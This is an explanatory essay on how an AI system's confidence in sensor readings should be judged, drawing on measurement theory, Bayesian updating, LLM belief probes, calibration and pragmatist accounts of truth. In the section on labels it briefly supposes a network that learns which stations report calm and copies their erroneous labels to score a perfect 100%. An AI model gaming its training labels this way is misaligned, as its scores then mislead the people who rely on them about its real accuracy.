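# Truth and justification standards for an AI system's confidence in what its sensors tell it

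## What is a sensor-based belief, and where does its confidence come from?

A sensor-based belief is a belief about the world that an artificial intelligence (AI) system forms from instrument readings. Driving software receives camera images and radar echoes, a flight computer receives air pressures, and a weather program may receive only numbers from a station hundreds of kilometres away. These systems have no other contact with the car ahead or the wind. A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to a belief, whether it states the number or only acts on it. Philosophers of measurement study how a reading can support a claim about the world, and statisticians and engineers study how sure anyone should be of the claim. More recently, researchers who train AI systems have also studied how to get a system to report what it believes.

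*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather-reporting AI that answers questions using a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. One day the station's anemometer (its wind gauge) jams, and from then on it shows "no wind" whatever the weather. Its readings keep arriving and look as they always did. What the system should believe about the wind, and how strongly, depends on more than those readings.

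### From the reading to the claim

The study of measurement has separate names for three things that everyday speech treats as one. An *indication* is the state of the instrument after a measurement, such as the digits on its display. The *measurand* is the quantity or condition in the world that people use the instrument to find out, such as an object's mass, whether a valve is open, or whether an object is still in a room. A *measurement outcome* is a claim about the measurand that a person or program infers from indications, with a statement of uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object whose mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%.

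Indications and outcomes are easy to confuse because they often share a numeral. A "0.0" on an anemometer is an indication, which describes the instrument. Inferring the outcome, "the air at the station is still", requires a model of the instrument, meaning a set of assumptions about how the device, the thing measured and the surroundings affect one another. A metal measuring rod expands in the heat, so a careful surveyor corrects its indications with an equation for thermal expansion, whose constants are themselves uncertain. An anemometer's cups need a little wind to overcome friction, so it may read zero in a range of light winds. Even the measurand can be vague, as when "wind speed" is given without a height or an averaging period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the same indications can support different outcomes under different models.

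An instrument can work perfectly and still mislead if the model used to interpret it is wrong. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close when pressure fell, and coolant escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control-room light for this valve "showed only that the signal had been sent" to close it. The light correctly indicated the command, but it falsely reassured anyone who took it as a sign of the valve's position.

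According to BTW Media, about two hours and twenty-two minutes passed before operators stopped the leak by shutting a second valve downstream. Other instruments had shown signs of the leak in the meantime: the drain piping was hotter than normal, radiation in the containment building was rising, and coolant pressure was falling. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators, who had been trained not to let it fill, cut back the emergency water supply. Once water and steam had mixed, the level was a poor indicator of how much coolant remained. Both the light and the level gauge were working, yet people could draw false conclusions from them. The light was only part of the cause of the accident, since the Commission also found deficient training and improper decisions. Inferring "valve shut" from "command sent" can lead to error because it assumes that valves respond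 to commands. If valves of this type closed on 99 commands in 100, the light alone would have supported a confidence of about 0.99, not certainty, that the valve was shut.

Friedl and colleagues call the measurand in such cases a *latent variable*, a fact that a given party can only infer, not observe. Which variables are latent depends on the observer. In their example, a drone streams its camera and lidar (laser ranging) data to a human operator. The true size and shape of the objects around the drone are latent for both, but the drone may infer them far better because the operator cannot interpret the raw lidar points. They also assume that a system is never mistaken about what it observes. In the wind gauge case, the system would therefore be certain that the report contains a zero, and would doubt only what that zero indicates about the wind.

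### Three zeros in a row

How much doubt there should be is a matter of arithmetic once the model is explicit. Friedl and colleagues put no numbers on their jammed anemometer, but simple ones will do. Take a program with a single job, which is to keep a probability that today is calm at one station. It works from these assumptions:

- Each day has a 0.1 chance of being calm, independently of every other day.
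- There is a 0.01 chance that the gauge has been stuck at zero from the start.
- A working gauge shows zero on every calm day and on no other day.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. A system *conditionalizes* when it replaces its old P(H) with P(H | E) each time it learns new evidence E. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats this as the model case of beliefs that change coherently over time.

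On the first day the gauge shows zero. Either the gauge has jammed, which has probability 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, or it works and the day is calm, which has probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The total probability of a zero reading is 0.109, so the probability of a jam is now 0.01 / 0.109, or 0.092, and the probability that the gauge works is 0.908. If the gauge works, the day is certainly calm, and if it has jammed, the reading carries no information and the chance of calm stays at 0.1. Confidence that today is calm is therefore 0.908 × 1 + 0.092 × 0.1 = 0.92.

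The update for the second zero starts from those results. A jam now contributes 0.0917 × 1 = 0.0917, and a working gauge on another calm day contributes 0.9083 × 0.1 = 0.0908. The probability of a jam therefore rises to 0.0917 / 0.1825, or 0.50. Confidence that the day is calm drops to 0.4975 + 0.5025 × 0.1 = 0.55.

After the third zero reading, the figures are 0.5025 for a jam and 0.4975 × 0.1 = 0.0498 for a working gauge. The probability of a jam is 0.5025 / (0.5025 + 0.0498) = 0.91, and confidence that today is calm is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.18.

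| Zeros in a row | Gauge has jammed | Today is calm | Tomorrow's reading will be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A jammed gauge is ten times as likely to show zero as a working one, so each zero multiplies the odds of a jam by ten, from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, then 100 to 99, then 1,000 to 99. As the zeros continue, confidence in calm approaches 0.10, the proportion of days that are calm, so the program has in effect stopped using the gauge. The capable weather reporter that Friedl and colleagues describe does much the same once it learns of the jam, answering from its prior probability for wind or from the other measurements. The calculation shows how a system could begin to suspect the jam from the zeros alone.

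The two later zeros also lower the program's confidence that the first day was calm, from 92% after one zero to 18% after three, because the assumptions treat all three days alike.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the initial chance of a jam is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, three zeros leave confidence in calm at 0.92 instead of 0.18. Assumptions about the weather matter too, because real calm tends to come in spells. If every calm day had an even chance of leading to another, a working gauge would be more likely to report a run of zeros. Three zeros would then leave confidence at 0.74, with the jam back at 1 in 100 and calm days still one in ten overall. Three programs with these different assumptions could receive identical reports and properly hold very different beliefs. A designer who wants to know where a system's confidence comes from has to look at its assumptions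 as well as its readings.

By far the worst setting is a jamming probability of zero, because multiplying it by ten still gives zero. After the first zero reading the program is certain that the day is calm, and it is just as certain after the hundredth, although by its own assumptions a run of a hundred calm days has a chance of 1 in 10^100. A second gauge that showed a gale would not help. If the program allowed that the second gauge might be faulty, it would attribute the gale reading to that fault. If it did not, the reading would be impossible on its assumptions, and Bayes' rule would require a division by zero. A programmer can cause this problem without explicitly entering a zero, by building a model that treats the gauge reading as the wind speed itself.

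### Whether the number is a belief

So far the "belief" has been one number in a short program, and some philosophers would say it isn't a belief at all. In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) discusses apps such as Google Maps, which estimates the traffic on a road from the movements of many phones. He holds that the app is not an epistemic agent and has no beliefs in any ordinary sense. It produces a "deliverance", a term he takes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa to avoid talking about what the app thinks or says. The driver is the one who believes there is a traffic jam, and uses the app as others use a thermometer. On this view, the program's 0.92 is also just an instrument reading, and only a forecaster who reads it has a belief about the wind.

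Grindrod also grants that the algorithm, not the driver, makes the difficult inferences, and that the driver deserves neither credit nor blame for them. This concession makes the dispute matter much less. The assumptions about jamming are in the program, and the forecaster may not know about them. Whatever we call the 0.92, we can still ask whether it is correct and whether the program's evidence supports it.

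Large language models, which generate text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), are a harder case because nobody wrote a variable for "probability of calm" into them. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the sceptics' argument that such a model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They say the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still came to track the truth in some domains as a means to that end. The anemometer illustrates the point on a small scale. A system built only to forecast tomorrow's reading has to get the last column of the table right, and to do that it must somehow track how likely a jam is. During a run of zeros the third and fourth columns always add up to 1.10, so anyone who has the forecast of the gauge can work out the confidence in calm. After three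 zeros, the system should be 92% sure that the gauge will show no wind tomorrow and 82% sure that there is wind today, which leaves 18% for calm.

Some evidence suggests that language models track hidden states in this way. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose hidden state produces visible symbols, much as weather produces instrument readings. The researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the *belief state* from a model's internal activations. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They fitted each probe on 1,000 positions in a sequence and tested it on another 4,000. The probes recovered the belief state better than control probes did, by margins that followed theoretical predictions. For one process,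 Mess3, the belief state and the forecast of the next symbol carry linearly equivalent information, so no linear probe can tell which of them a model represents. A run of zeros from the anemometer would be ambiguous in the same way.

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model holds a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for when an internal representation counts as belief-like.

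The *accuracy* standard requires the representation to be mostly right about things the system should know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the system performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs but decided against it, since reasonableness is harder to test and explains success less well. As a result, a reasonable belief can still count against a system's accuracy. On the first day at a station with a jammed gauge, a confidence of 0.92 in calm is entirely reasonable, but nine times in ten the day is windy. It is also easy for a probe to seem accurate without detecting truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that appeared to detect truth in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When negated sentences were added to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and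 60%.

*Coherence* requires that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a statement is reworded, so that 0.92 for "calm" goes with 0.08 for "not calm". It is too weak by itself, because many other properties are just as coherent, such as what most people in the West believe. *Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, such as wind and the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this criterion partly for the convenience of the people doing the decoding, and they cite some weak evidence that current models fail it.

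A representation meets the *use* criterion if the system draws on it to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether performance drops, though without a full account of how the model works they cannot say exactly what should change. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria and reported strong accuracy in large models, reliable changes in behaviour when they steered the activations, and moderate coherence. By training probes on varied data, they found directions for truth that held across domains.

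Another approach infers belief from a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and test whether it predicts what a model does. They gave each model 16 prompts on each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds. A single number could encode any behaviour if the rules for reading it were loose enough, so they required the chance of choosing an action to move steadily in one direction as the belief increased. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer ranked the other answers correctly in roughly 80% to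 95% of cases, while weaker models did much worse.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the probabilities that capable models state are relatively good measurements of the inferred belief. In measurement terms, the stated probability is an indication and the belief is the measurand, so the listener needs a model of the AI system much as the system needs a model of its gauge. It is uncertain how far this result applies to sensors, because the questions all had two possible answers and none of the tasks depended on an instrument that might have failed.

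The short anemometer program is an easier case than any language model because its confidence is a variable that an engineer can inspect, so checking it against the four criteria takes no probes. It could still fail the use criterion if it computed 0.18 correctly but went on printing "calm" because its output template copies the gauge. Friedl and colleagues' modest sense of "belief" is enough for most questions about truth and confidence. They represent a system's beliefs as its model of the causes at work in its surroundings, and they claim nothing about minds or consciousness.

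### Two meanings of calibration, and two standards

Engineers and statisticians use "calibration" to mean different things. *Instrument calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values of the quantity it measures. Those values come from a reference, which is an instrument or procedure whose results people accept as correct for the purpose. For example, a technician might place an anemometer in a wind tunnel next to a trusted gauge and record both readings at each speed. *Confidence calibration* means that a system's confidence in its beliefs matches how often they are true. Of the beliefs it holds with 80% confidence, 80% should be true.

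Suppose there are 100,000 stations, far enough apart to have separate weather, and 1,000 of them have gauges stuck at zero. On the first day 10,900 gauges show zero, and the day really is calm at 10,000 of those stations, or 92%. After three days 1,099 gauges have shown only zeros, and the third day is calm at 199 of those stations, or 18%. The program that allows for jamming therefore has calibrated confidence in both cases, even though some of its gauges are useless. The program that rules out jamming is certain of calm at all 1,099 stations and wrong at 900 of them. The jammed gauges might all have passed their wind tunnel tests before they jammed. By contrast, a gauge that always reads 2 metres per second too low is poorly calibrated as an instrument, but it does no harm to a program that allows for the error. Confidence calibration is only one of the properties statisticians look for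 when they score probabilities.

Calibration in this sense depends on how many beliefs are true, so it assumes a standard for what makes a belief right. Under the *pragmatic standard*, a belief is right when acting on it reliably succeeds. Under the *correspondence standard*, a belief is right when it matches how the measured world is. This assumes that the measurand has a true value, which some philosophers of measurement deny. A belief can meet the pragmatic standard and fail the correspondence standard. For example, a program that reports calm every day from a harbour with a stuck gauge may be wrong about the wind nine days in ten, but if no boat ever leaves that harbour, nobody who acts on its reports will be harmed.

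## Is there a true value for the belief to match?

A program that reports calm from a windy harbour is wrong only if the air there had an actual speed different from the one it reported. Realists about measurement hold that quantities such as length, mass and wind speed have values whether or not anyone measures them, and that a measurement is an estimate of such a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three philosophers who defend this view in different ways.

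Rigid rods can be put in order from shorter to longer, and two rods laid end to end can match a third. Chris Swoyer thinks the best explanation is that length itself has this structure, so that one length can be the sum of two others even if nobody has ever compared them. For J. D. Trout, an ammeter is reliable because a certain current tends to turn its needle by a certain angle, and a different current would have turned it by a different angle. The jammed anemometer's reading no longer depends on the wind in this way. Joel Michell goes further and holds that numbers are ratios between quantities, so someone who finds that a table is 2.34 metres long has discovered a ratio that exists in the world.

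Realists base their case mainly on how scientists work. Scientists talk about errors and try to reduce them, and it is hard to say what an error is if the quantity has no value of its own. New procedures usually improve on old ones, and different procedures often agree, which is easy to explain if they respond to the same fact. These arguments are strongest against *operationalism*, the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who stated this view in 1927, accepted that length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are strictly two concepts. By that reasoning, a car's camera and radar measure two different distances to the vehicle ahead, and a difference between their readings is not an error by either sensor.

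### Judging accuracy without the answer

Nobody can place a measurement next to the true value to see how far off it is. In the classical treatment, which de Courtenay and Grégis (2017) describe in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, each indication is the sum of two unknowns:

y_i = TV + e_i

Here y_i is the i-th indication, TV is the true value and e_i is the error in that indication. Repeating the measurement shows how much the indications scatter, and averaging them reduces the effect of the scatter. But averaging doesn't remove *systematic* errors, which shift every indication in the same way. For example, if a gauge reads 2 metres per second too low and also has random errors of about 1 metre per second, the average of 100 independent readings has a random error of only about 1/√100 = 0.1 metres per second, but the systematic error is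 still 2 metres per second.

An engineer can't detect the shift from the hundred readings alone. A second gauge of another design could reveal it, but that gauge has errors too, and if both were calibrated in the same faulty wind tunnel, they would agree and both be wrong. The realist can easily define accuracy as closeness to the true value, but has no direct way to check it.

### The thermometer problem

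For some quantities the problem was once worse, because no trusted instrument existed. Early thermometers contained mercury, alcohol or water. All three kinds could be set to show 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but their readings differed between those points. When the mercury thermometer showed 50, the alcohol one showed 44 and the water one 26.

The philosopher Hasok Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means relating to laws). *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on Chang's book of the same name, explains the problem. An experimenter wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but cannot observe it, so the experimenter infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y), but the experimenter cannot test that law without already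 knowing X.

Jean-André De Luc tried to get round this in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. His scale had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. Mercury came closest to his calculations, reading 38.6 for a mixture he calculated to be at 40.0, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected this assumption and argued that mixtures must be hotter than De Luc calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a different version of the theory that heat is a substance, concluded that they must be colder. They could not settle the disagreement without a thermometer they all trusted.

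Bas van Fraassen calls the general form of this circle the *problem of coordination*: testing a theory about a quantity requires reliable measurements, and showing that the measurements are reliable requires a theory. One response is to choose a standard by convention. As Tal (2013) recounts in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly with temperature until people pick one as the standard.

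Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, found a test that needed much less theory. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, he reasoned, then thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this *comparability*. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, using an air thermometer to set the conditions:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference |
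|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

He then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. Up to about 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 °C. From then on, he used only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100 °C.

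Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) rightly adds that Regnault had shown the air thermometer's rival to be inconsistent, but had not proved the air thermometer correct. The test can disqualify a type of instrument but cannot certify one, since a thousand anemometers all jammed at zero would be perfectly comparable. Even gases did not all behave alike. At 320 °C, a thermometer that Regnault filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer. The test also assumes what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, and that people simply cannot accept something as real if it violates it.

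Chang argues that scientists can go round the circle many times and improve something on each pass, so they do not need to break it. He calls this *epistemic iteration*. People began with sensations of hot and cold, which were good enough to show that early instruments roughly tracked something. They then used the instruments to correct their sensations, and better instruments allowed sharper tests of theory, which led to better instruments. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns temperature into electric current, and got −40.5 °C. He had already checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of his result. Later William Thomson defined temperature through thermodynamics, without reference to any particular fluid. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*,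 his experiments with James Joule showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes.

This history is a problem for Mach's view that the choice of fluid is a mere convention. If it were, Regnault could simply have declared mercury the standard, but he would then have had to specify which glass to use and explain why thermometers made with other glass disagreed. The evidence for realism is still weaker than it looks, because although we would expect growing agreement among theories and instruments if they were approaching a true temperature, Chang and van Fraassen can describe the same growth as an increase in coherence without positing a true temperature.

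### Which temperature, of which water?

Paul Teller raises a different objection in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*. He argues that the phrase "the temperature of the water in this glass" doesn't pick out a single number. Saying that a measurement of that temperature is right to a tenth of a degree seems to assume such a number, but the water is slightly warmer in one place than in another, and the phrase doesn't specify which place counts or how to average. He makes the same point about the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at eight o'clock on a given evening, which varies slightly depending on whether the vestibule is included, whether the doors are open, and whether there is an audience.

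The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a denial that the quantities of physics have definite values in reality. Teller's claim is narrower. He takes no position on whether nature contains exact quantities, and says only that our words do not refer to them.

Teller argues that replacing the exact value with a range doesn't solve the problem, because people usually understand the range as containing an exact true value. A realist could instead collect the values that result from every way of completing the description, but the completed descriptions would still use idealized notions, such as velocity at an instant, that Teller thinks match nothing in the real world. The theories behind the terms are also idealized. "Mass" means different things in Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum field theory, and physicists do not know what would become of the concept in a better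 theory.

This argument is persuasive about the last decimal places, but it matters much less for the mistakes that make sensors dangerous. "The distance to the car ahead" may be vague by several centimetres, depending on which parts of the two cars one measures between, but if it is about 30 metres, no way of making it precise would make it 3. The wind speed in a gale is not zero, however one averages it. Yes-or-no measurands are similar. A bag on the table is in the room, even though a bag lying across the threshold may be neither in the room nor out of it. Teller can accept all of this, because he calls the exact value a useful idealization and says that knowing the world imperfectly is still knowing what it is like. In *Pan-Perspectival Realism Explained and Defended*, he argues that looking for oneself would not avoid the problem, because words for what people perceive fail to refer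 in the same way.

Van Fraassen objects that this leaves open what makes a statement about temperature true. In *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, he proposes that quantity terms refer to parts of theoretical models. A theory succeeds if the procedures it classes as measurements of one quantity give consistent results. His example is the sensors that a car's engine computer uses to measure incoming air flow. One kind works by heat and another by the movement of a small vane, and a model of the flowing gas relates the two. An engineer can check whether their signals are consistent, within their margins of error, without asking what "the real flow" refers to in nature.

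Van Fraassen gives up truth as a match with the world, at least for terms of this kind, but the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. His standard, which he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, requires every proper way of determining the quantity to give the same result, including ways this particular car isn't equipped to use. A car whose only air-flow sensor reads half of what it should therefore fails his standard as well as the realist's.

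### Accuracy as a spread of reasonable values

Metrologists, the scientists who maintain measurement standards, have faced the same difficulty. Older statistical methods treated errors as random draws from an endless series of repetitions. A systematic error stays the same in every repetition, so this approach has no good way to give it a probability. De Courtenay and Grégis attribute the turn towards Bayesian methods to this failure. In these methods, a probability expresses a degree of belief and can cover both random and systematic errors.

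The idea of accuracy changed too. On the *uncertainty-based* conception, an outcome is accurate to the extent that the values someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the data and background knowledge, lie close together. If the evidence allows any wind speed from 5 to 7 metres per second, the outcome is less accurate than one that allows only 5.8 to 6.2. The definition does not mention a true value. Eran Tal counts this as one of at least five senses in which scientists use the word "accuracy". For a wind gauge they come to roughly the following:

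- *Metaphysical*: how close the measured speed is to the true speed.
- *Epistemic*: how close together the speeds are that one could reasonably attribute to the wind. This is the uncertainty-based sense.
- *Operational*: how close the measured speed is to the result from a measurement standard.
- *Comparative*: how closely the results of different gauges or procedures agree.
- *Pragmatic*: whether the measurement is accurate enough for a particular use, such as deciding when to close a bridge.

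Two gauges calibrated in the same faulty wind tunnel can have excellent comparative accuracy, because their readings agree closely, but poor metaphysical accuracy, because those readings are far from the true value.

The epistemic sense is kept from being a matter of opinion by the work of deciding which values are reasonable. *Calibration: Modelling the measurement process* (Tal, 2017) treats instrument calibration as building and testing models of the whole measurement process. Suppose an anemometer in a wind tunnel gives 9.6 ± 0.3 metres per second and the reference gives 10.2 ± 0.2. The ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the models has left something out. The anemometer may slow the air around it, or the reference may stand in a faster part of the tunnel. The technician has to model these effects, correct for them, and check whether the two results then agree.

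Teller quotes Tal's condition for when the stated uncertainties are good enough. The measurements must come from sufficiently diverse processes, their results must differ by no more than the stated uncertainties, and those uncertainties must come from appropriate models of each process. Because of the last requirement, the technician can't just widen both ranges until they overlap. Metrologists use this approach to test the atomic clocks that define the second. They model each clock in more detail while continually comparing the clocks with one another.

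### Does this give up correspondence?

The metrologists' own handbook, the 1993 *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, does not replace truth with reasonableness on the evidence, though the uncertainty-based conception could be read that way. Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, quote its statement that the new definition is "not inconsistent" with the older idea of a range that contains the true value. The handbook's objection to true values is that nobody can know them.

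Mari and Giordani apply truth to claims within a model, and uncertainty to how well the model fits the real object. To find the area of a sheet of paper, for example, a person treats it as a rectangle and multiplies the sides. It can be simply true that this rectangle has a certain area. The real sheet is not quite a rectangle, and uncertainty expresses how far the model may be from the paper. De Courtenay and Grégis instead keep the true value as a target that measurers share. They argue that without one, it would be unclear what people are doing when they correct a result.

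That argument seems right, and the jammed anemometer shows why. After one reading of zero, the program that allowed for jamming was reasonably 92% confident of calm. If the gauge had jammed and a gale was blowing, someone who later finds the jam will say that "calm" was false. With only the epistemic sense of accuracy, we can say that the evidence has changed and a different range is now reasonable, but not that the earlier belief was wrong about the wind. The uncertainty-based conception is better understood as an account of what justifies a measurement outcome. It gives up certainty about the true value and, with Teller's argument, exactness, but it keeps the correspondence standard for any claim with a sensible margin. "The wind is between 5 and 7 metres per second" is true if the speed falls in that range on every acceptable way of making "the wind" precise. Some cases will be borderline,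 as they are for most words.

### Labels are measurements too

People who train AI systems often call their labels "ground truth". A label is the answer a system learns to give for an example, and it is usually itself a measurement outcome, from an instrument or a person's judgement. Take again the 100,000 wind stations, 1,000 of them with jammed gauges, and suppose an engineer uses their readings as labels to train a network to judge from satellite images whether each station is calm. The jammed gauges are wrong on nine days in ten, so 0.9% of all labels are wrong. A network that is always right about the wind will score 99.1% against these labels. If the network can tell which station an image comes from, it can learn which stations always report calm, copy their readings, and score 100%.

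Weather forecasting depends on more elaborate labels. Thermometers and wind gauges don't cover every place, so meteorologists reconstruct past weather by *data assimilation*, which combines the available observations with a forecast from a computer model of the atmosphere. Such a reconstruction over many years is called a *reanalysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses these estimates as a puzzle about what counts as measurement, because they can give reliable values for places that no instrument observed, and scientists use them as data for testing climate models.

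The principle can be shown with one number. Suppose the computer model puts the wind at 8 metres per second, with a typical error of 2, and a station reports 11, with a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each value by one over the square of its error. The station gets four times the weight of the model:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 11 = 10.4

The combined value has a typical error of about 0.9. A hundred kilometres out to sea, with no station nearby, the reanalysis may have only the computer model's value of 8, which has a typical error of 2. The archive records each value as the wind at its place and time.

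The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning forecasting system, AIFS, in daily operation since February 2025. It learned mainly from ERA5, the Centre's own reanalysis. If the true wind speed was 11 and the reanalysis has 8, training rewards a system like this for answering 8 and penalizes it for answering 11. Scoring a network against labels that contain errors can make it look worse or better than it is. If the network's errors have a typical size of 1.5 and are independent of label errors of typical size 2, its measured error will be √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. If it has learned to reproduce the label errors exactly, its measured error will be zero, although its real errors have a typical size of 2.

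Reanalysis is still a reasonable choice of label, because it draws on far more evidence than any single gauge and nobody has the true wind field to train on. But a score against it measures accuracy in something like the operational sense, with the reanalysis as the standard. A forecaster can learn more by comparing the network with station readings that the reanalysis did not use. These two numbers still describe different things, because a reanalysis value represents a grid square tens of kilometres wide and an anemometer measures the air at one point. In hilly country both could be correct and still differ by several metres per second, so the forecaster needs a model of how wind varies within the square before counting the difference as an error.

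## Can success in action replace truth as the standard?

Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, the founders of pragmatism, all connected truth with practice, but in different ways. None of them held the crude view that beliefs should be judged only by the results of acting on them. On that view, there would be nothing wrong with the program that reports calm from a windy harbour, as long as no boat went out.

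### Peirce, James and Dewey

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce defined the truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will ultimately agree. By this definition the harbour program is wrong, because anyone who checked at the quay with a working gauge would overturn its report. The definition does not depend on whether a belief is useful. Peirce wanted to explain what difference it makes to say that a belief matches reality, and he answered that a true belief would survive every further test.

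Peirce's definition has trouble with facts that leave no trace. If nobody measured the wind at the harbour on a certain night last year, perhaps no inquiry could now settle how strong it was, though it surely had some strength. Peirce raised this difficulty himself and replied that nobody can know of a clear question that investigation would fail to answer if it went on long enough. His reply expresses a hope that investigation would answer every such question, but doesn't prove that it would.

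James came closer to identifying truth with usefulness. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", though he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks of a house at the end of it. The thought is true because it can lead him to the house. James still held that true ideas agree with reality, but he took this to mean that they guide people successfully in dealing with the things they are about.

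Bertrand Russell objected that false beliefs can work well, and that it is no easier to find out whether a belief works than whether it is true. The second objection is especially serious for machines, because a machine also has to measure whether it succeeded, and its belief about that can be false. Suppose a warehouse robot judges from the pressure on its gripper that it has picked up a box. If the pressure sensor sticks, the robot will record one success after another while the boxes stay on the shelf.

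Dewey preferred to talk about inquiry, which he described in *Logic* (1938) as starting from a doubtful situation and ending in a settled one. The result has *warranted assertibility*, meaning that the inquiry gives good grounds for asserting it, although later inquiry may remove those grounds. The anemometer program's 92% confidence in calm after one zero reading had this kind of warrant whether or not the gauge had jammed, so warranted assertibility is a standard for justification, not truth. Dewey replied to Russell's criticism in 1941 that he did accept correspondence, in the sense that a key answers to a lock.

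So only James offers something like the pragmatic standard, and he judges beliefs by how well they work in the long run, which is hard to apply to a machine that has to act now.

### What success can say about meaning

Another tradition uses success to explain what a belief is about. Frank Ramsey, in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful exactly when they are poisonous, so Ramsey said we could call the behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) develops the idea by defining a belief's truth condition as whatever would guarantee that the actions the belief causes, in combination with any desire, fulfil that desire. This theory keeps truth as correspondence and uses success to determine what the belief has to correspond to.

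Aircraft altimeters show why this is useful. An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to a height. Above a certain level, all pilots set their altimeters to a standard sea-level pressure of 1013 hectopascals, whatever the weather. If the actual sea-level pressure is 993, every altimeter reads roughly 550 feet too high, but the aircraft still keep safely apart because they all have the same error. If a flight computer uses its altimeter reading only to keep clear of other traffic, it will succeed as long as the reading corresponds to the right pressure. On Whyte's theory, the reading is then a true belief about pressure rather than a false one about height. If the computer also has to clear a mountain, the reading has to be right about height, and a 550-foot error could be fatal.

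The usual objection to tying truth to success is that errors can cancel. Suppose a robot's camera places every box 10 centimetres too far to the left, and its arm reaches 10 centimetres to the right of wherever the robot sends it. The robot is wrong about both where the box is and where its arm will go, yet it grasps the box every time, so even a long run of successes doesn't show that its beliefs are true.

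Defenders of success semantics reply that a belief's truth condition must guarantee success without help from other mistakes. If an engineer corrects only the arm, the robot starts to miss. But this reply seems circular, since it explains the truth of one belief by assuming that the robot's other beliefs are true. Robert Brandom added in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that an action can also fail because of obstacles about which the agent has no beliefs. A defender can answer the charge of circularity by determining the truth conditions of all the beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations, but this works only if the robot has enough different tasks. Telling a person where the box is would expose the camera's error, and putting a box down on a painted mark would expose the arm's.

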